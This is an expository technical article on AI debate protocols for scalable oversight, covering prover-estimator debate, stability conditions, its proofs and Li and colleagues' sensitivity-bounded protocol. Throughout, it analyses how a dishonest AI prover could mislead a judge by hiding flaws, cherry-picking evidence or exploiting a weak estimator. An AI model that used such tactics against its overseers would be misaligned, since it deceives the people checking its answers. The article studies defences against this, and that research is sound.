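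A person can't play this part, for the same reason that nobody can judge a contract for a tenant whose value is 37. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since a standard method extends any table of bits to a low-degree polynomial. However, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to read the whole database to compute it. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

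Using one prover instead of two does not remove the requirements of doubly-efficient debate. The honest prover must still run the whole procedure and answer every question in it, and the verifier must have a description of the procedure from the start. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the protocols in practice. They also leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to describe. For example, a model might learn to recognise unsafe bridges even though no engineer can write down the steps.

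## Prover-estimator debate and its guarantee

Doubly-efficient debate deals with obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out everything. Prover-estimator debate instead makes Bob's task easier and lets Alice again split a claim into subclaims and defend only one of them. Alice, the prover, makes the claim and splits it, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true.

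Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025). The main theorem in the original preprint had an error because it needed stable arguments to be defined by marginal probabilities, but the preprint used conditional ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this in July 2026, and the new theorem's conditions and payoffs differ from those in earlier summaries.

### One debate, round by round

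Suppose researchers have run seven trials of a medicine, and the question is whether most of them show that it lowers blood pressure. A trial shows this if most of seven claims about its methods are true, and each claim depends on seven small judgements that a person can make. This argument has width q = 7 and depth d = 3, with 7³ = 343 judgements at the bottom. Everyone knows the rule for combining each set of seven answers, which here is a majority vote.

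The rewards depend on a number ρ (rho), which limits how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. For a majority vote among seven, ρ = 4 is enough. Alice first answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states a probability p that the right answer is yes. A random draw that both sides trust then gives "yes" with probability p, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1), here 1/256, if the draw matches her answer.

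After this opening, the rounds count down from d to 1. In round k:

1. Alice declares that Bob's current probability p is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0).
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims. With seven subclaims there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns it into a verdict m, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
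5. Alice receives her declared sign times (m − p), divided by ρ^k, and Bob loses the same amount.
6. She picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p.

In round 0, a person judges the last remaining claim, and Alice receives her sign times the difference between the person's verdict and p. The most she can win or lose is 1/64 in round 3, 1/16 in round 2, 1/4 in round 1 and 1 at the end, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round. (The payoff formula printed with the protocol leaves out the opening reward, but both proofs include it.)

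Until round 0, the rewards only test whether Bob's estimates agree with one another. Alice must declare his estimate "too high" or "too low" before she sees his new estimates. If he gives the medicine a probability of 0.3 but his estimates for the trials produce a "yes" half the time, Alice earns 0.2/64 on average for having declared "too low".

In round 0, Alice also has to supply the evidence that the person judges, without seeing the rest of the debate. As with the copies in cross-examination, this prevents her from inventing evidence to suit the path the debate has taken, so all her evidence has to come from a single underlying argument.

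### How Bob copes with a hidden flaw

For example, Alice falsely claims that 10,403 is prime and defends the claim by denying that any of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so his opening estimate of the probability that it is prime is 0, and Alice gets no opening reward. He then reports that exactly one of the ten denials is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Any combination drawn from this distribution contains a false denial, so the verdict is "not prime", which agrees with his opening estimate.

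Alice continues with the interval 12–21. Bob gives probability 0.9 that it contains no factor, and she says this is too low. She then denies, for each of the ten numbers in the interval, that it is a factor. Bob replies that all ten denials are true with probability 0.9 and that otherwise exactly one is false, so his estimates are still consistent. In the last round she picks one number. Bob's estimate that it is not a factor is 0.99, and she says this is too low as well. If she chose blindly, she gains 0.01 from this round in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero.

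Bob can do this only because he is allowed to link his estimates. If he had treated the ten denials as independent, each true with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten were true would have been about 35%. That would contradict his opening estimate of 0, and Alice would profit from having declared that estimate too low.

Now suppose Alice secretly knows the factor. She can always choose an interval that doesn't contain it and gain an average of 0.01 per debate. But a Bob who can run Alice's strategy can see which interval she would choose, and if her choices are always safe, he can raise his estimate for that interval. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice relies on Bob's ability to learn from her choices whatever knowledge she uses to make them.

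### What an honest Alice needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee an honest Alice her payoff only if her argument meets two conditions. The first is that it must be A-provable, where A is the set of strategies available to Alice, such as all language models of a certain size. A decomposition is A-provable with probability 1 − γ if, on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions, a single strategy in A correctly answers the main question, every subclaim at every level and every judgement at the bottom. In the medicine example, the strategy must get 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400 answers right. In a single debate Alice assesses only 22 of them, the main claim and three sets of seven, but she can't know in advance which ones.

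The argument also has to be stable. The marginal probability of a subclaim is the probability that it is true, regardless of whether the other subclaims are. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever all of Bob's marginal probabilities are within ε of the right answers (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one).

Suppose four of the seven trials really support the medicine. Bob can overturn the majority by making one of these four come out false. If he gives each of them a 5% chance of being the false one, the verdict is wrong 20% of the time, so ρ has to be at least 4. If five trials support the medicine, he has to make two of them false at once, and errors of 5% make the verdict wrong only 12.5% of the time.

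*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining evidence. If two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, a majority vote has ρ = 4, no matter how many papers there are. If a claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are, ρ equals q, because Bob can be nearly right about each subclaim and still insist that one of them is false.

Without stability, the guarantee can fail, as the argument about prime numbers shows. Suppose an honest Alice defends the true claim that 10,399 is prime. She makes the same ten denials, all of them true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, her guaranteed payoff would be 1/4³, or about 0.016. But her average payoff is zero until the last round, where the person confirms her denial and she gains 0.01. Setting ρ to 10 would restore the guarantee but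 lower it to 0.001.

The same definition explains the correction of 2026. Suppose all seven trials support the medicine. Bob reports that with probability 0.175 a random four of them are false, and that otherwise all seven are true. Each trial then has a 10% marginal probability of being false, but the verdict is wrong 17.5% of the time. The earlier definition covered only estimates that stayed within ε of the truth whatever values had been drawn for the previous subclaims. Bob's report breaks that limit, because once one trial is drawn as false, the next is false with probability 1/2. If every conditional probability had to stay within 10% of the truth, the verdict would be wrong less than 0.3% of the time. The majority vote would therefore look about 64 times as stable as it is when Bob links his errors, which the protocol allows.

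The corrected definition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that one can calculate with a linear program.

Alice can sometimes make a delicate argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each judgement and going with the majority. This only helps if the evidence is independent. Seven trials that used the same faulty blood pressure monitor may all give the same wrong result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol does not check independence, so someone has to establish it by other means.

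Some steps may have no independent alternatives. In AISI's example, an argument first elaborates the problem and then presents evidence, so a mistake in the elaboration could invalidate everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows such steps, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### The main theorem

The main result, Theorem 6.1, gives Alice's average payoff from above and below. It assumes some fixed distribution of questions.

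- Completeness: if the decomposition is A-provable and ρ-stable, each with probability 1 − γ, then Alice has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however powerful. This holds on at least a share 1 − 2γ of the questions.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff over all questions to at most P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here P[A(x) = L(x)] is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by computing more.

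With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 60% of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.0023 plus the margin.

Soundness requires neither of the two conditions on the argument. If Alice splits an easy question into subclaims that nobody can answer, or makes everything depend on one delicate step, Bob can still limit her payoff. An honest Alice may lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability does not give a dishonest Alice a way to win. However, a dishonest Alice may be able to win if she has used a majority vote to make the argument stable, because the vote itself may give a wrong answer when the evidence only appears to be independent.

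### Why an honest Alice gets paid

In the proof of completeness, the honest Alice knows whether each claim is true, so she declares "too low" for true claims and "too high" for false ones. She continues with the subclaim for which Bob's marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

Suppose the medicine works but Bob opens with 0.7 instead of 1. Alice's opening reward falls to 0.7/256 on average. In round 3, Bob can choose trial estimates that make the verdict "yes" 70% of the time, which matches his opening estimate, so Alice earns nothing. But with ρ = 4, he can move the verdict by 0.3 only if at least one of those estimates is wrong by 0.3/4 = 0.075 or more. Alice continues with that trial.

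If Bob also keeps his estimates consistent in the next two rounds, Alice can still find an error of at least 0.019 and then one of at least 0.0047. The person's verdict exposes this last error when the stake is 1. Bob's error can shrink by a factor of at most 4 per round while the stakes grow by a factor of 4, so Alice receives at least 0.3/64 at the end. Her total is at least 1.9/256, almost twice what she would have earned against an honest Bob.

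The general proof considers every way Bob might spread his errors over the rounds. Let e₄ be the error in his opening estimate, and let e₃, e₂ and e₁ be the largest errors in his estimates for the subclaims in rounds 3, 2 and 1. The table shows the most he can gain on average at each stage, compared with always reporting the truth.

| Stage | Bob's greatest average gain |
|---|---|
| Opening | e₄/256 |
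| Round 3 | (4e₃ − e₄)/64 |
| Round 2 | (4e₂ − e₃)/16 |
| Round 1 | (4e₁ − e₂)/4 |
| Round 0 | −e₁ |

In round 3, for example, stability lets Bob push the verdict away from the truth by at most 4e₃, and he loses e₄ because his earlier estimate was wrong by that much. When we add up the rows, 4e₃/64 cancels e₃/16, 4e₂/16 cancels e₂/4, and 4e₁/4 cancels e₁, leaving only e₄/256 − e₄/64 = −3e₄/256. A wrong opening estimate therefore costs Bob money whatever he estimates later, and if his opening estimate is right, later errors gain him nothing. His best reply is to tell the truth, which leaves Alice with exactly 1/256.

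For any ρ and d, the total is −(ρ − 1)/ρ^(d+1) times the opening error. (The sum printed in the paper contains a slip. It gives Bob's last term as a gain of ε₀, where it should be a loss, −ε₁ in the paper's notation. With that change, the sum equals the total that the paper states.)

### Why a dishonest Alice earns little

The soundness proof fixes Alice's strategy and constructs a Bob to oppose it. Tests that use what Alice knows must be unable to distinguish this Bob's estimates from the truth, but he does not have to know the right answers.

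*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and others, introduced this idea for predictions about individuals. For example, a forecaster might say 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Counting rainy days can't distinguish weather simulated from her forecasts from the real weather. A test that also uses barometer readings can, because real rain is more common when the pressure is low. According to the paper, if predictions can pass every efficient test, even a very sceptical scientist could not refute them by observation alone.

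Brown-Cohen and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Let g(x) be the right answers to the subclaims that come up on input x, and h(x) the distribution that Bob reports for them. A test f takes the input, a set of answers and Bob's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth to within δ if, for every test f in a stated class,

|average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z = g(x) − average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x)| < δ.

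The class contains only small circuits that may call Alice's strategy a few times. The averages are taken over all the inputs that come up, so Bob's estimate for any particular input may be far off.

Suppose 1,000 subclaims come up over many debates and 600 of them are true. Alice calls 500 of them true, of which 400 are true, and calls the other 500 false, of which 200 are true. Bob begins by giving every subclaim a probability of 50%. One possible test counts how many of the subclaims Alice calls true are marked true in a set of answers. The count is 400 for the correct answers but only about 250 for answers drawn from Bob's estimates. Bob corrects this by moving to 80% for the subclaims Alice calls true and 40% for those she calls false. After that, no test that relies only on Alice's verdicts can distinguish answers drawn from his estimates from the correct ones, even though he doesn't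 know which 300 of her verdicts are wrong.

The proof applies this correction repeatedly using online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce changing losses. Bob starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test can still distinguish his estimates from the truth by δ or more, the method shifts his probabilities to reduce the difference. Each shift brings them closer to the truth on average, so the process must end. The number of steps depends on q and δ, but not on the number or difficulty of the questions. The final Bob is a circuit that repeats all these corrections, calling Alice's strategy wherever a test called it. A circuit that may call a strategy available to Alice at each gate is called an A-circuit.

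Alice's rewards now become small for the following reasons:

1. Her opening reward counts how often the draw matches her answer, and this is itself one of the tests. It therefore pays almost the same as if the draw had produced the right answer every time, which is P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1), give or take δ.
2. Her reward in each later round is also a test, so replacing Bob's drawn answers with the right ones changes it by less than δ.
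3. With the right answers, the verdict m is the right answer to the current claim. Alice then profits only if she has picked a claim on which Bob was wrong and named the direction of his error. If she could do this reliably, her choices would form a test that tells his earlier estimates from the truth, and no such test has an advantage of δ.

Alice can therefore gain less than 2δ in each later round. Setting δ to roughly η divided by twice the number of rounds keeps the total below η.

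The third step assumes that the agreed rule gives the right verdict whenever every subclaim is answered correctly, however Alice splits the claim. If she could choose seven favourable trials out of a hundred, a majority of her seven could support a useless medicine, and Bob could lose even if he estimated every subclaim perfectly. The rule therefore has to exclude this kind of cherry-picking.

### Alice has to be right and Bob only has to doubt

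The theorem requires far more of an honest Alice than of an honest Bob. She has to answer every subclaim correctly. In the equilibrium result, dishonesty means giving a wrong answer to the main question. Bob can be wrong about many subclaims as long as Alice can't use her strategy to detect a pattern in his mistakes. He may be completely unsure about every subclaim if she has no better idea of the answers.

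This standard for Bob is a formal kind of honesty that is weaker than both correctness and sincerity. In the example with 1,000 subclaims, suppose Bob knows from a private source exactly which ones are false. If he still reports 80% and 40%, he is concealing most of what he knows, but his estimates pass every test based on Alice's verdicts, just as they would if he believed them.

The theorem makes no allowance for uncertainty in Alice's answers. If she gets each of the 400 answers in the medicine example right with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance that she gets them all right is less than 2%, so the argument hardly ever meets the definition of A-provability. Even at 99.99%, she would get all 400 right on only about 96% of questions. The definition seems stricter than a single debate needs, since most of those errors would never come up. A related problem, which AISI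 lists as open, is whether one can relax the requirement that Alice estimate probabilities accurately enough to know where to continue.

If Alice is 90% sure of her answer, with good reason, she therefore has no guaranteed payoff. She could declare that Bob's estimates are about right whenever she isn't sure, which would protect her from losses in those rounds. But the completeness proof relies on her exposing every error Bob makes, and she can't do that if she doesn't know which estimates are wrong.

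### What follows at equilibrium

Theorem 6.1 compares payoffs but doesn't determine how a trained Alice will behave. Theorem 6.2 bounds how often Alice answers wrongly in games where she commits to a strategy first and Bob then replies. If α is less than ε/ρ^(d+1), and nearly all questions have A-provable, ρ-stable arguments, then Alice answers less than a 5ε fraction of the questions wrongly in every α-approximate equilibrium.

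Setting ε to 1% shows where the 5 comes from. Payoffs here are in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 in the medicine example. Alice would earn at least 0.98 by playing the honest strategy. The missing 0.02 allows for questions without a suitable argument. If her actual strategy is wrong on a share γ of questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her to at most 1 − γ + 0.01, where 0.01 is the margin η. Bob's actual reply may fall short of his best one by up to α, which is less than another 0.01, so she earns less than 1 − γ + 0.02. In an approximate equilibrium, Alice can't gain more than α by becoming honest, so 0.98 − (1 − γ + 0.02) must be less than 0.01, which means γ is less than 5%.

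These tolerances are very small. Both players have to be within 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, of their best payoffs, while Alice's payoff from a single debate can range from about −1.33 to 1.33. The allowance for questions without a suitable argument is 0.02/256. Since one misjudged claim can lower an honest Alice's payoff by up to 1 in the last round, in the worst case only about one question in 13,000 may go wrong in this way.

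Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked. If it is close to 1/256 when Bob plays his best reply, she must be answering almost all questions correctly. If it is much lower, either training hasn't reached an equilibrium or too many questions lack a stable argument that she can prove. This check requires a strong Bob, because Alice can also get a high payoff by exploiting a weak one.

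### The cost of a good Bob

The circuit that the proof constructs for Bob has a size proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) comes from his having to handle every combination of answers to q subclaims. It is 64 for two subclaims, about two million for seven, and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. For a vote over 99 papers, it exceeds 10⁸⁹, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding evidence can make an argument more stable, but if all of it enters a single vote, Bob's work grows exponentially.

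The margin η also has to be smaller than the honest payoff, or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest play. In the medicine example with ε = 1%, η is 0.01/256. The formula then gives about 10¹⁷ gates for each bit of the question, before any constant factor, so it would be easier to check all 343 judgements directly.

The theorem is meant for much larger arguments, where checking everything takes q^d judgements. But η is inversely proportional to ρ^(d+1), so the size of Bob's circuit contains a factor of ρ^(2(d+1)). In a deep argument with fixed q, this construction can therefore take less computation than checking everything only if ρ² is less than q. When ρ is 4, that means at least 17 subclaims per split, for which 2^(3q) is already about 2 × 10¹⁵. A better construction might need far less computation, and AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of the factors or prove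 that it is necessary. The protocol saves human work in any case, because each debate ends with one question to a person.

A second difficulty is that nobody can run the procedure that produces Bob, because at every step it compares his estimates with the right answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. AISI expects that an exponential procedure is probably unavoidable in general, and asks for a proof of this or for natural assumptions under which a faster procedure would work.

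In practice, a developer would train Bob and hope he comes close to the circuit in the proof. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol with two copies of a small language model and report that it did not produce truthful play. Their experiment is weak evidence about the theorem, since they trained the estimator directly on a stronger model's answers instead of on the protocol's rewards. But it does show that a developer can't assume training will produce a good Bob.

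The proof also lets Bob compute more than Alice does, since he has to call her strategy many times. This is more realistic than requiring him to find a hidden factor, and a developer who owns both models can give Bob more computing power. But if Alice is already the largest model the developer can afford to run, the required Bob may be too expensive.

### A guarantee about averages

Even a perfect Bob protects the judge only on average, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. In the debate about 10,403, Alice's claim is false, but she makes a small profit if the random draw in round 1 goes her way (90% probability) and the person then confirms her last denial (99% probability). This happens in about 89% of such debates. Her losses in the rest cancel these profits, so she has no reason to make such claims, but a judge who sees only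 one debate will usually see her win.

The errors that remain at equilibrium may also be concentrated in particular kinds of questions. If ε is 1% and the developer trains on 10,000 questions, the theorem allows Alice to get almost 500 wrong. Those could include all 200 questions about drug interactions, for example, if her other answers were good enough. Bob's construction has the same weakness, since his estimates have to match the truth only on average over the questions that come up. A developer who cares especially about drug interactions would need to make them a larger share of the questions, or choose ε small enough that 200 wrong answers would break the bound. With 10,000 questions, ε would have to be at most 0.4%, which makes η smaller and Bob's circuit more than six times as large.

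## Debate with a limit on how sensitive an argument may be

Prover-estimator debate needs a Bob that nobody knows how to construct, and it protects the judge only on average. In October 2026, Li and colleagues, who had all worked on the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, published a protocol that avoids both drawbacks for the same class of problems. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but now she has to answer all of them herself. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to a few of her answers, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for further debate.

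### The protocol

Suppose there are now nine trials of the medicine. The medicine works if most trials support it, and a trial supports it if most of nine small judgements about it come out "yes". Alice first answers the main question. The debate then has d rounds, here two, and each round goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them yes or no. Under the agreed rule, here a majority vote, her answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the current claim. If they don't, she loses.
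2. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer, and otherwise Bob wins.

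As before, the rule has to reject splits in which Alice picks only favourable trials. It may also reject sound splits that people find hard to check, and Alice loses if she proposes one of these.

### Measuring sensitivity

Let f be the rule that turns the q answers into a verdict, and z the list of answers Alice has given. A sensitive block is a set B of subclaims such that reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims changes the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the largest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive blocks without overloading any subclaim:

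fbs(f, z) = maximum of Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the blocks that contain i have total weight at most 1.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

fbs(f, z) = minimum of Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the subclaims in it have total weight at least 1.

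*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the first program a fractional packing of blocks and the second a fractional hitting set, because its weights tᵢ have to "hit" every block.

Suppose Alice says that six of the nine trials support the medicine. If one of these six answers is wrong, the remaining five are still a majority, but if two are wrong, only four remain. The smallest sensitive blocks are therefore the 15 pairs of trials that she calls supportive. Three pairs with no trial in common can each have weight 1, so the sensitivity is at least 3. In the dual, Bob gives each of the six trials a weight of 1/2. Every sensitive block contains at least two of them, so its total weight is at least 1. The six weights add up to 3, so the sensitivity is exactly 3. Dividing each weight by this sum gives Bob's sampling probabilities, which are 1/6 for each of the six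 trials.

If the rule is that all nine subclaims must be true, and Alice says they are, then every subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Each can have weight 1 in both programs, so the sensitivity is 9.

Fractional weights matter when blocks overlap. If Alice says that all nine trials support the medicine, a majority vote changes only if at least five of her answers are wrong. Any two blocks of five share at least one trial, so using only whole blocks would give a sensitivity of 1. But there are 126 blocks of five, and each trial belongs to 70 of them, so giving each block a weight of 1/70 yields a total of 1.8.

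Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the right answers is at most ρ. Scaling down the weights on the blocks gives the probabilities with which a dishonest estimator would choose each set of errors to do the most damage.

In the new protocol, Bob measures sensitivity at the answers Alice gives, so he doesn't need to know the correct ones. A dishonest Alice can make her argument look less sensitive by claiming a large majority, but then she has to tell more lies. If at most four trials support the medicine and she claims five, she may need only one lie, but the sensitivity is 5. If she claims all nine, the sensitivity is 1.8, but at least five of her nine answers are false.

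The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to two 2013 papers, one by Avishay Tal and the other by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, titled *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan also explain how to use the dual weights for a spot-check. A verifier checks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's weight and rejects if it finds a wrong one. In the medicine example, the verifier would toss a coin for each of the six trials and check three of them on average. Two false answers would both go unchecked with probability 1/4. In Li and colleagues' version, Bob draws a single trial instead, because each debate follows only one line of argument.

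### Why the protocol works

By the completeness theorem, Alice wins with certainty by always telling the truth if she can produce the splits, correctly answer every claim that occurs in them, and keep the sensitivity at the right answers within ρ. Her answers are consistent because the rule turns right answers into the right verdict. They pass Bob's check by assumption, and the person agrees with her at the end. In one run of the medicine debate she gives 19 answers, but she must be able to answer any of the 91 claims that might come up.

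For soundness, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Reversing exactly those answers would make all the answers right and correct the verdict, so B is a sensitive block. Its dual weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is defending a wrong answer again, and the same argument applies to the next round. After d rounds, the person contradicts her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

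If six of the nine answers in each round are yes, a false answer makes Alice lose each run with probability at least 1/9. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can reject her answer after a single loss. The probability that a false answer passes 26 runs is at most (8/9)²⁶, or 4.7%. These runs take at most 26 human judgements, one per run, whereas checking the whole argument would take 81.

The table compares this with other arguments of the same size, assuming that ρ is high enough to admit them and that both rounds follow the same pattern.

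| Rule and Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a false answer per run | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, nine of nine true | 1.8 | 31% | 9 |
| Majority, six of nine true | 3 | 11% | 26 |
| Majority, five of nine true | 5 | 4% | 74 |
| All must be true, nine of nine true | 9 | 1.2% | 242 |

In the last row, random sampling takes three times as many judgements as simply checking all 81. The savings are much larger for wide arguments with clear majorities. If each claim rests on 99 papers, two thirds of which support it, the sensitivity is just under 4. At depth 5, about 3,100 runs are enough for 95%, while the full argument has more than nine billion judgements. Bob's work is also light, since he can write down his weights for a majority vote without solving anything. By contrast, the circuit constructed for Bob in prover-estimator debate would be impossibly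 large for a vote this wide. (For an irregular rule, Bob's linear program may have up to 2^q constraints, so q has to stay small.)

Rejecting Alice after a single loss works only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge gets 1% of questions wrong, an honest Alice loses at least one of the 26 runs about 23% of the time.

### A limit for every checker

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if human judgement is a black box. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that has access to the whole tree of subclaims, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can query the oracle at most m times.

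Suppose the medicine works because six of the nine trials support it, and each of these six has six favourable judgements out of nine. Suppose we then pick two of the six trials at random, pick two favourable judgements at random in each, and reverse the person's verdict on these four. Both trials lose their majority, which leaves four supportive trials, so the right answer changes to no. Each of the 36 favourable judgements has a 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9 chance of being reversed, so a checker that asks m questions asks about a reversed one with probability at most m/9. If it asks about none of them and Alice sends the same messages as before, the checker sees the same conversation and gives the same verdict, which is now wrong.

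In general, if every split has sensitivity at least ρ at the right answers, then for any checker that asks m questions, some change to the person's verdicts reverses the right answer but shifts the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that must be right with probability 1 − ε both before and after the change therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. For 95% reliability in the medicine example, this lower bound is 9 questions. The protocol uses 26, about three times the bound, and this ratio stays close to three for larger trees.

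Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the limit applies to the particular argument under debate, not just to the worst argument of its size. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If nine subclaims rested on the same question, asking it once would settle them all. The limit also applies only to the given tree, so it doesn't rule out an argument for the same conclusion that takes less work to debate.

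The limit counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so the theorem doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where a person answers one question but Bob runs through the whole procedure. When Bob is an AI system, his questions are predictions of what people would say, so the theorem limits the total work of Bob and the judge, not just human time.

For single provers, *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no proof system can give short proofs for all computations that consult a random oracle, even if it only has to withstand provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues trace this to computations whose output depends on every one of the oracle's answers, like the contract with one exceptional combination. Their robustness condition amounts to low sensitivity with equal weights on all answers. A procedure that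 tolerates errors in 1% of the answers has a sensitivity of at most 100.

### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy has to be built around Alice's, but here he uses the same sampling method whatever Alice does and never needs to know whether a trial supports the medicine. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. Alice has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing a run for each wrong answer, so her errors can't build up unpunished in one kind of question. As late as July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary.

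For Alice, the claim is exactly right when the three conditions of the completeness theorem hold, since no strategy can do better than winning every time. For Bob, it is only approximately right, because if Alice always lies about the first two trials, a Bob who always picks the first trial does better in a single run than one who follows the protocol. Over 26 runs, a Bob who follows the protocol catches a false answer at least 95% of the time, so no other strategy can beat his by more than five percentage points.

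Honesty also means something different for each debater. Bob is honest if he follows the prescribed program, and he makes no claims about the medicine. Alice is honest if she gives correct answers, and she can't say that she is unsure.

This makes the protocol hard on an Alice who is sincere but slightly wrong. Suppose five trials support the medicine, but she says six because she misread one. Her main answer is still right, but Bob draws the misread trial one time in six, and she then loses with probability at least 1/3. Over 26 runs, she loses at least once with probability at least 77%. Counting her losses instead of rejecting her after the first doesn't always help. If all six judgements she relies on for the misread trial are wrong, she loses one run in six, while a liar who spreads her false answers carefully loses only one in nine.

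It is also uncertain whether training would produce these strategies. Li and colleagues say that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium. But the training signal is weak when false answers lose only one debate in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a debater that lies carefully loses about once in a thousand debates.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the more general criticism that a winning strategy can exist without the learner ever finding it. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn this from one verdict per debate. They construct problems that debaters can't learn by opposing each other but can learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause disproportionately many mistakes.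 For some problems on which the best learner makes ten mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes at least proportional to 10k. These results show that a theorem about the best strategy isn't enough to predict what debaters will learn. They don't show that training would fail with Li and colleagues' protocol, because Lechner and colleagues study a general form of debate and not that protocol.

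### Long proofs and other delicate arguments

Alice loses if she has no argument of low sensitivity, even when she is truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same consequence in prover-estimator debate, which they see as erring on the side of safety. They consider it unavoidable because their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are highly sensitive.

A mathematical proof might have 300 steps, each of which needs a person's judgement. If Alice defends the proof by presenting all the steps at once, the sensitivity is 300. She could instead split the proof into three parts, each part into three more, and so on, which reduces the sensitivity to 3 per round. But this takes six rounds, and Bob is then guaranteed only a 1/3⁶ (1 in 729) chance of finding a single faulty step. With ρ = 3 and two rounds, she can defend at most nine steps that all have to be right.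 If Alice instead says that the proof is wrong and can name a faulty step, the sensitivity is 1 however long the proof is, because nobody can reverse her verdict without reversing her answer about that step.

Li and colleagues reply that such arguments are suspect if people have to judge every step. They consider the restriction "very natural" for claims that involve fuzzy human judgement. A simple calculation supports their view. If a person judges each of 300 steps correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is about 5%, so a verdict that depends on all 300 would mean little even if the debate were honest.

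The reply is weaker where the steps are precise, because a competent mathematician may be justified in trusting a long proof, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, in a language such as Lean, and using debate for the rest. This would work well if every problem were either precise or supported by plenty of separate evidence, and they call that condition an optimistic hope.

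Some problems seem to be neither. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau gives the example of whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A debater could argue from what makes a proof natural, but Pfau finds it unclear what independent evidence would look like. Beth Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate without any human translations. It may know what a sentence means but have no compact and stable argument for its translation, although she adds that such cases may be rare.

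Irving notes in the same discussion that stability would be easy to achieve if Alice didn't also have to know the answers. Extending a problem to numbers other than 0 and 1, as arithmetisation does, would provide any amount of redundant evidence, but Alice can use that evidence only if she can answer the new subclaims.

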